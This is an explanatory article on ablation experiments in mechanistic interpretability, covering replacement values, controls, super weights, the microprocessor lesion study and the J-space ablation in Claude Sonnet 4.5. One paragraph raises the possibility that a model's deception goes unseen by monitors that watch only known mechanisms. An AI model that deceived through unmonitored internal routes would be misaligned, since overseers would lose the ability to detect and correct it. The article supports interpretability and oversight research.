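# What removing an internal mechanism from a neural network shows, and what it implies about mechanisms not yet found

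## What is ablation, and what is it used to show?

Ablation means removing or overwriting an internal part of a trained neural network while the network runs, to see how its output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that its counterpart in neuroscience is the lesion study, in which the experimenter assumes that a brain region helped to produce a behaviour if damage to that region impairs the behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, run the same kind of experiment on language models. Unlike neuroscientists, they can overwrite exactly the part they choose and restore it a moment later.

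Researchers need ablation experiments because nobody designs the inside of a language model, so there is no record of what each part does. Developers design a training process, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the network acquires its capabilities during training. (A capability is a kind of task that the model performs above chance on a stated test.)

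### How a transformer works

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To write a sentence, the model picks a token using these scores, adds it to the text and runs again.

At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as little more than a code for the token at that position, then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from the residual stream at one position and add it to the stream at another. The second is a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each neuron computes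 one number from the vector and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into scores for the next token.

Heads and MLP blocks only ever add to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream at any depth as a plain sum:

$$h = \text{token embedding} + \text{outputs of all earlier heads} + \text{outputs of all earlier MLP blocks}$$

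An experimenter can therefore remove a single term from the sum and keep the others. But every later layer takes this sum as its input, so removing a head in layer 10 changes what layers 11 onwards receive. The measured result then includes any changes in what those later layers do.

The residual stream also carries output from many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. There is therefore little reason to expect each dimension to carry only one piece of information.

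### Features, circuits and mechanisms

A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can ablate, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction in activation space. Activations are the values inside the model on a given input, and activation space is the space of vectors they can form. The parts that the architecture supplies, such as neurons and heads, make poor units of meaning because a single one often responds to several unrelated things.

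Researchers look instead for features, though they have not agreed on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the word's possible meanings. The most important meaning for ablation is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or property. For example, a model could have a direction for "this text is French", and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

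On a widely held hypothesis called superposition, a model can store more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool built on this idea. It is a small network which researchers train to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \ldots, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

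Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries. The reconstruction always misses something, and the dictionary depends on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which a model could refuse harmful requests, but SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

A mechanism is a set of components that interact to produce some behaviour or capability. A circuit describes the mechanism for one task as a graph, and that description can be wrong or incomplete. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the graph's nodes as typically attention heads or MLP blocks, and its edges as the flow of information between them. The best-known example is the circuit of attention heads that researchers traced for indirect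 object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model. In this task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

### The common forms of ablation

To "remove" a component, the experimenter has to choose a replacement for its output, because the later layers will still receive some value. Here $a(x)$ denotes the component's output on input $x$.

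| Form | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $a(x) \leftarrow 0$ |
| Mean ablation | $a(x) \leftarrow$ the average of $a(x')$ over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | $a(x) \leftarrow a(x')$, where $x'$ is another input |
| Projecting out a direction | $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$, where $v$ is a direction of length one |

Zero ablation is the simplest and harshest kind of ablation. A head's output on any input is its average output plus a deviation specific to that input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this distinction to compare the two methods. Later layers were trained with the average always present, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head carried nothing relevant to the task. This is the usual explanation for why zero ablation is so severe. Mean ablation can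 be too mild. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and the main experiments returned to zero ablation.

Mean ablation can replace a component's output with a value the component never normally produces. For example, if a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, its mean is 0. Resample ablation instead inserts +1 or −1, and the experimenter averages the damage over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling "probably the most principled" of the usual options because each replacement is a value that occurs naturally.

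The result then depends on the other input. If an experimenter takes activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them into "the capital of France is", the output may change from Paris to Rome. This change identifies components that carry information about the country. Components that carry the information that the answer is a city will show no effect, because both prompts call for a city.

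Projecting out a direction leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$, and the formula subtracts that much. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the product is 3 and the result is $(0, 4)$. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the operation at every layer and token position. If it were applied at only one layer, later layers could write the same direction back in.

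The measured damage from an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage on average. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the damage to the median component under the best constant was 33.0% of the damage under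 mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. For that component, most of the damage measured with zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.

### Measuring the effect

The ablation effect is a subtraction:

$$\text{ablation effect} = \text{performance before} - \text{performance after}$$

The effect of an ablation is the score before the removal minus the score after it, or the reverse if the measure is a loss, where lower is better. Suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 two-step questions correctly, such as "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Paris?" An experimenter removes head A and the score drops to 30, an effect of 60 points. Removing almost any part of a network may lower the score, so the experimenter also removes ten other randomly chosen heads, one at a time, for comparison. The average score after these removals is 86,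 an effect of 4 points. Head A therefore matters far more to this task than a typical head does. If removing head A lowers the score on simple recall questions only from 95 to 93, the damage is also selective.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into the measure. They ablate a whole circuit, then a random set of other components of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

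$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy under the random ablation} - \text{accuracy under the circuit ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Applied to head A, with the single-head removals as the control, this gives (86 − 30) / 90, or about 0.62.

Ablating a direction also requires a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a direction in an 80-layer model that is linked to responses that derail. In two splits of the data, the intact model derailed on 21 and 23 of 50 completions. Projecting out a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed completions, while projecting out the fitted direction left 9 and 5. Removing the fitted direction therefore reduced the counts by 12 and 18, compared with 2 and 0 for the control. The direction accounts for much of the derailing, but clearly not all of it.

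A random direction is a weak control, though. In a space of $d$ dimensions, it captures on average only $1/d$ of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes the activation very little. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) ran this control on 472 pairs of concept and model, with ten random directions for each, and measured how well the activations still separated inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Removing the concept's own direction reduced that separation at about 2,550 times the median rate for a random direction. This ratio is large partly because it grows with the width of the model, but the result does rule out the possibility that removing any direction at all would have had the same effect.

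### Two inferences from one result

The first inference is that a part matters for a capability if the model loses that capability when the part is removed. The model could answer two-step questions but cannot do so without head A, so head A matters for them. The experiment directly supports the claim that head A is necessary in context, meaning that the capability fails without it on the inputs tested and with the rest of the model unchanged. Further ablations with other replacement values, inputs or tasks can strengthen or weaken the case.

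Even a sound ablation result doesn't establish what the removed component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from causal role, since the same loss may fit several accounts of what the component does. Li and Subramani's results illustrate the difference. Removing most of their circuits of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than the random control. Yet removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks (5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits). This suggests that the components were important, but mostly across tasks rather than to one in particular. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other components may make up for the loss, a process researchers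 call self-repair.

The second inference is from the same result to how many other mechanisms remain undiscovered. People may be tempted to conclude either that the part responsible for reasoning has been found and little of consequence is left, or that one unexpected mechanism is a sign of many more. They could draw either conclusion from the J-space, a small set of internal representations in Anthropic's Claude models. Removing it impairs unspoken multi-step reasoning but largely spares fluent text.

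An ablation effect is poor evidence of how many other mechanisms a model has. It is a difference between two runs of one model, and a mechanism that plays no part in the tested task contributes nothing to that difference. Removing head A could lower two models' scores on two-step questions by 60 points each, even if the first had no other mechanism worth mentioning and the second had forty, all serving untested tasks. To tell the models apart, researchers would need to know how thoroughly anyone had searched, how likely the search was to find a mechanism of a given kind if it were there, and how much of the model's behaviour the known mechanisms fail to account for. An inventory can lack an entry because of the text used to make it, as with the SAEs that had no good feature for refusal.

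The second question matters most to people who want to know what governs a model's behaviour, for instance to monitor it for deception. By watching a known mechanism, they learn only about behaviour produced through that mechanism. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what anyone understands of how they do it. They warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Elhage and colleagues (2021) observed that creators and users routinely discover capabilities in large models even years after training. Until someone discovers such a capability, there is no test for it, so an ablation that destroyed it would appear to have no effect.

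## If removing a part destroys a capability, was that part its mechanism?

An ablation can show that a model needs a part to perform a task. That doesn't make the part the mechanism for the task, because a model also needs parts that do none of the work specific to it. The inference starts from three premises:

1. The intact model had the capability.
2. The experimenter changed only this part. The test inputs and the rest of the weights stayed the same, and anything else that changed inside the model changed because of the ablation.
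3. After the ablation, the model scored no better than chance on the same test.

If these premises hold, the part was necessary in context, for those inputs and that replacement value. Many real results are weaker, as in the earlier example, where the model still answered 30% of the two-step questions correctly without head A.

A researcher can conclude that the part was the mechanism only if nothing else explains the loss. This means ruling out at least three other explanations. The model may depend on the part for every task, the value used to replace the part's output may have caused the damage, or the model may still work out the answer but be unable to express it.

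### Necessity, sufficiency and doing the work

A part is sufficient for a capability if supplying that part is enough to bring the capability about. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to testing claims about circuits, compares tests of sufficiency to electrical stimulation of the brain. In one such test, the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted input, where it fails, and inserts the part's activation from a run where it succeeded. The measure is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

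$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after insertion} - \text{score on corrupted inputs}}{\text{score on clean inputs} - \text{score on corrupted inputs}}$$

If the scores are 90 on clean inputs, 10 on corrupted ones and 70 after the insertion, the recovery is 60/80, or 0.75.

A part can be necessary without being sufficient, for instance if it only supplies an input that other parts need. It can also be sufficient without being necessary, if another part can do the same job. And a part can pass both tests without doing the work itself. *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of a factory's power line, which doesn't make anything, even though cutting it stops production and reconnecting it restarts it.

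The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a stricter standard in 2007, called mutual manipulability. Changing the part must change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour must change the part. For a language model, a researcher could train away the ability to complete the Mary-and-John sentences, then check whether the attention heads that copy the name have stopped copying. According to *The Neuroscience Lens*, researchers rarely test in this direction.

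### Enabling conditions

The power line is an enabling condition, meaning that this capability and many others depend on it. In *The brain as an engineering problem*, the psychologist Richard Gregory (1961) used the example of a radio to make the point about brain lesions. If a radio starts to howl when someone removes a resistor, that doesn't show that the resistor's job was to suppress howling. The remaining circuit produces the howl. Similarly, a patient's symptoms show how the rest of the brain behaves after the damage, which may be a poor guide to what the missing tissue did.

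In an extreme example, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ruined the language model Llama-7B by setting one of its roughly seven billion weights to zero (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and unlike activations, they stay the same from one input to the next. The researchers called the one they removed a super weight, and for comparison they removed the 7,000 largest other weights instead. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

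| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

Removing the super weight cut accuracy from 73.51% to 0.52% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The super weight was therefore necessary in context for predicting last words. But it would be wrong to call it the mechanism for predicting last words, because removing it also damaged the model's other capabilities.

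Yu and colleagues also found that the weight, which sits in an early MLP block, helps to produce one enormous activation that persists through the later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) had found that such activations stay largely constant across inputs and act as bias terms, fixed amounts that the model adds on every run. A constant carries no information about whether the question is about France or Italy. But this activation accounts for only part of the weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy.

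Not every model is known to have a super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published. In five other models, they removed the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. This is weak evidence that those five lack a super weight, because Yu and colleagues found super weights through spikes in activations, and the one in Llama-7B is not that model's largest weight.

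Models also differ in how much they depend on a single dimension of the residual stream. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes such a dimension in LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens rather than from left to right. Its activation is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier, at every position in the text. Removing it makes the model repeat tokens in a loop, whatever the prompt. Removing the dimension with the largest activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model of similar size, caused only a minor drop in accuracy on a small set of maths problems.

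Broad collapse like this is easy to spot. A model can still write mostly fluent text after the J-space is removed, so the J-space is not an enabling condition for everything. An enabling condition for only some tasks is harder to recognise. For example, dozens of tasks could depend on a head that copies words from earlier in the text, while other tasks don't use it. A researcher who removed this head and tested one task that needs copying and one that doesn't would see damage only to the first, and could mistake a general copying head for that task's mechanism.

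### Damage from the replacement value

An ablation can push later layers into states that never occurred in training, and the capability may fail for that reason alone. Li and Janson's optimal ablation, the method of searching for the least damaging constant, puts a limit on this. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's output on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ for its output when the experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The optimal replacement is the constant with the smallest expected loss over the task's inputs $D$:

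$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson usually start from the component's mean and adjust it step by step to reduce the loss.

No replacement value chosen independently of the input does less damage on average than $a^*$. Zero ablation and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can at best match it. The expected damage from resample ablation is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the expected damage from the least damaging one.

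On the Mary-and-John task, most of the damage measured with the usual methods disappeared when the best constant was used instead. But this was one task in one small model, so the result may not hold for others.

The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical prompt with different names. They consider this perhaps the best earlier measure when a suitable prompt exists, because the other words still match and the replacement is less likely to disrupt later layers. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher using zero ablation could therefore misidentify the most important component.

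Even the best constant may slightly disrupt later layers, so the remaining damage may not come only from missing information. But optimal ablation does keep some enabling conditions from being mistaken for mechanisms. If a component's output never changes, the best constant is its usual output, and the measured damage is zero. The enormous activation produced by a super weight comes close to this case. The output of the head that copies words for dozens of tasks varies with the text, so optimal ablation would still show that the model needs it.

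### A cut output route

People can lose the ability to answer a question but still understand it. Damage to Broca's area typically impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses this pair of findings as its standard example. An examiner who accepted only spoken answers could conclude that a patient with damage to Broca's area had not understood the questions.

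The same ambiguity arises with super weights. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the removal roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. The removal may have stopped the model from working out that winter is cold, or the model may still work this out but predict "the" because the removal makes common words more likely in general.

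An experiment on OLMo-7B, another open model, suggests that a model can keep much of its ability even when its output is ruined. When Subramanian and colleagues removed its super weights, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model doesn't have to write anything in this test, because the experimenter counts the answer with the lowest perplexity as its choice. Random guessing among the four answers would score about 25%, so the model kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy above chance. If the experimenters had asked for written answers, they would probably have concluded that the model had lost the knowledge.

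In the smaller OLMo-1B, by contrast, accuracy on the same questions fell from about 61% to 27%. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have been too damaged to choose even among four fixed answers.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to read the answer from the damaged model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the answer is present in some form, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that this doesn't show that the model uses it. It is stronger evidence if the damaged model can still give the answer in another way, for example by ranking options.

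### What the controls rule out

The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same kind, but this can't rule out that the original part was only an enabling condition. The super weight passes this control, since removing 7,000 other weights had almost no effect.

To detect an enabling condition, the experimenter has to test other capabilities. Neuropsychologists speak of a dissociation when damage to one brain area impairs function X but not function Y. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, explains that in a double dissociation there is also a second area where damage impairs Y but not X. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, and Tim Shallice set out its logic at length in 1988.

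Suppose that an experimenter tests a model on two-step questions and on spelling corrections, then removes head A and head B in turn (the numbers are invented):

| | Two-step questions | Spelling corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 95 |
| Head A removed | 30 | 93 |
| Head B removed | 87 | 40 |

Removing head A lowers the score on two-step questions by 60 points and on spelling by 2. This result alone could be explained by two-step questions being the more fragile task, so that any serious damage would affect them first. The results for head B rule out that explanation, because removing it lowers the score on the questions by 3 points and on spelling by 55.

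The table also rules out an explanation in which both tasks draw on one shared resource and the two ablations only remove different amounts of it. If more of the resource always meant an equal or better score on both tasks, the first column would imply that less of it remains after removing head A than after removing head B (30 against 87), but the second column would imply the opposite (93 against 40), which is a contradiction.

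*The Neuroscience Lens* extends the table to any number of circuits and tasks. Removing each circuit should badly impair its own task and barely affect the others. Li and Subramani's circuits fell well short of this because they were hardly specific to their own tasks.

A double dissociation still leaves several explanations open. Two separate output routes would produce the same pattern as two separate mechanisms. For example, a person who can write but not speak and another who can speak but not write may understand language equally well. Researchers have also long disputed whether the method presupposes that the mind consists of separate modules, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes extensive criticism of that assumption. *From Action to Cognition*, a paper on how brain areas take on several functions, argues that lesion studies have contributed mainly by identifying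 the components of cognition, rather than by finding specialised areas of the brain. On this more modest reading, the table shows that answering two-step questions and correcting spelling depend on partly different things, but it shows much less about what heads A and B do.

Replacing content inside a network with different content gives more specific evidence than deleting it. In the earlier example, replacing France with Italy could change a model's answer from Paris to Rome. General damage would be very unlikely to produce Rome. An enabling condition with a constant output couldn't produce it either, because the swap would replace that output with an identical one. The new answer also shows that the output route still works.

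The control doesn't show where the computation happens, because a component may carry information that an earlier one computed. It also requires two prompts that differ only in the content of interest. Li and Janson note that such pairs can be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially for general behaviours. Because the two prompts share most of their content, the inserted activation may still contain useful information about the original prompt, so a small effect is difficult to interpret.

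### The lesion study of a microprocessor

Researchers can rarely check these inferences, because nobody knows how a brain or a language model really works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed every connection between its 3,510 transistors, which gave Jonas and Kording a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

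They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that could matter for some games but not others, and disabling some of these stopped only one game.

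The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to a game. Removing one can still stop only Donkey Kong, presumably because the games use somewhat different operations as they start. By the usual reasoning, that would make it a Donkey Kong transistor, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

The study also exposes a weakness in double dissociation. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a perfect double dissociation. We can correctly infer that the two games depend on partly different transistors, but neither transistor contains anything about the content of its game.

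Jonas and Kording blame the tasks as well as the method. Starting a game involves many operations at once, so a failure could come from any of them. They suggest they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. They also warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains, which have far more parallel connections and can sometimes shift a function to another region after damage.

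One response is that a single transistor is the wrong thing to remove. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the video card is necessary for the display. Her conclusion is sensible because the card is a functional unit, but the parable leaves open whether she has understood how the computer works. Jonas and Kording likewise concede that removing a whole graphics chip might separate functions in a gross way, but they would not call the result understanding. With brains, it is hard even to choose a functional unit to remove. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* observes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has the neat hierarchy of a chip. Researchers who ablate attention heads have the same difficulty in choosing what to remove.

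Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded that removing parts one at a time is unreliable. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders, with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect, so an experimenter who tested only whole neurons would have dismissed it. But removing just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than removing any other single part.

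Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. They drew 1,000 random orderings of the parts and averaged the difference that part $i$ made when it joined the parts ahead of it:

$$\phi_i = \text{average over orderings of } \big[\text{score}(S \cup \{i\}) - \text{score}(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of parts ahead of $i$ in the ordering, and every part outside the set in brackets is disabled. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential neuron in the network.

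This is a better measure of how much a part contributes, but it doesn't fully answer Jonas and Kording's objection that lesions fail to show what a transistor does. A binary adder that Donkey Kong needs could have a large Shapley value for the game, even though all it does is add. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional part.

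### Stating the claim

The microprocessor results are true as statements about what happened: disabling a certain transistor did stop Donkey Kong from starting. The error comes in when someone restates this as a claim about what the transistor is for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* proposes that researchers guard against such slips by naming their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For head A under mean ablation, the estimand could be

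$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[s(M(x)) - s(M_A(x, \bar{a}))\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of two-step questions, $s$ gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{a}$ is the head's mean output over a stated reference set. An estimate of 0.60 means that this replacement costs 60 points of accuracy on questions like these. The formula contains no term for what head A computes.

The paper also says researchers should state which explanations their experiment can't distinguish. Its analogy is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Deleting head A can't show whether the head works out the intermediate answer or merely passes it on. Researchers would need a different intervention to find out, such as one on the head's inputs.

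In the paper's main example, a researcher changes a model's activations, and the model then refuses harmful requests at a different rate. The researcher can conclude that intervening at that point changes refusal under the conditions tested. The experiment doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal).

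Published work often leaves these assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method, and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Many treated a good score on a validation measure, such as a large ablation effect, as support for the causal claim itself. A second check by two human coders on a sample of 30 gave similar results, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

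Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For head A, one assumption is that the mean is a harmless replacement. If using the best constant instead of the mean shrank the 60-point drop to 10 points, most of the original effect would have come from the replacement value, and the case for head A would be much weaker.

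## What is lost when the J-space is removed from a language model?

When researchers suppress the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model still writes fluent text and does well on multiple-choice tests. But under the strongest ablation, it fails nearly all two-step questions that it must answer without writing out its steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported these results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once, but the ablation results don't depend on that comparison.

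Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that the model could put into words, and only later found that multi-step reasoning relies on them. They searched with the Jacobian lens, so that lens also determines what the ablation removes.

### The Jacobian lens

The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to any number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ carries through the remaining layers and changes the stream at the final layer, at position $t$ and at later positions. A Jacobian is the table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer per unit of change in one number at layer $\ell$.

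A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects what that prompt is about. In a question about legs, for example, an activation for "spider" may raise the score of "eight", which it wouldn't do in most other texts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of a position $t$ and an equal or later position $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \text{ over all passages and pairs } (t, t')$$

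The average keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words, such as "spider" itself. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here, norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8".

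Each token in the vocabulary also has its own direction at layer $\ell$, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call a lens vector. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last steps directly to a middle layer, without $J_\ell$. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian-lens vector for the unstated intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens vector for the same word.

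### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough sum of lens vectors could reproduce any activation. If the J-space were everything the lens vectors can express, it could be the entire stream, and removing it would leave nothing. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a few vectors at a time. They split an activation into

$$h_\ell = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \ldots + c_k v_k + r, \quad \text{with all } c_i \geq 0$$

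where the $v_i$ are lens vectors and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The sum is the J-space component of the activation, and the remainder $r$ is everything else.

Gurnee and colleagues got the limit of 25 by adding lens vectors to the sum until the next one improved the fit less than a vector from a random set of the same size would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors at this point was about 25. Together, these vectors never account for more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the random set explains.

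Twenty-five active vectors probably represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several vectors often represent facets of the same thing, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this. When they gave the model lists of unrelated words, the lens showed, at any point, only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer.

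The J-space also has meaningful contents only from about layer 38 to about layer 92, on a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100. In earlier layers the lens mostly returns noise, and in the last few it returns the token the model is about to write.

### How the ablation works

Gurnee and colleagues first run the intact model on the text and record its ten most likely next tokens at each position. They then run the model again and do the following at every position, in each layer of a chosen range:

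1. Find the ten lens vectors that are most strongly active.
2. Spare any whose token is among the ten likely next tokens from the intact run.
3. Remove the others by setting the residual stream's projection onto each of them to zero.

The second step protects the output route. Without it, the experimenters could delete the answer just as the model was about to write it and mistake this for a failure of reasoning. They used three strengths of ablation (light, medium and heavy), which differ only in the range of layers ablated. As a control, they removed random directions in the same layers as the medium ablation.

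Ablating the J-space differs from ablating an attention head because the experimenter removes different directions at every position, depending on which concepts are active there. The ablation also removes only part of the J-space. About 25 lens vectors are typically active, and the ablation removes at most ten of them in each layer.

The ablation also doesn't erase the concepts themselves. Gurnee and colleagues measured the model's representation of a concept as a vector, by recording the model's activations after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space, so most of the model's representation of "spider" probably survives the ablation, in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

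### Which tasks survive

At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's next-token prediction much less than it did on two-step questions. Where the prediction did change, the intact model had often relied on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model instead wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

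Gurnee and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an intact copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Result for the ablated Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near its intact score, even under heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding an answer in a given passage), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English), classifying sentiment, picking the odd one out |
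| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, completing analogies, translation, summarisation, TriviaQA (trivia questions), decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
| Much less damage with written working than without | GSM8K (school maths problems), tested both ways |

The intact model answered almost all of the two-step questions correctly, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. General damage would not explain the whole pattern well. If ablation had weakened Sonnet 4.5 evenly, the result would presumably resemble a smaller model, but the ablated Sonnet 4.5 was much worse than Haiku 4.5 on seven tasks and barely declined on five others.

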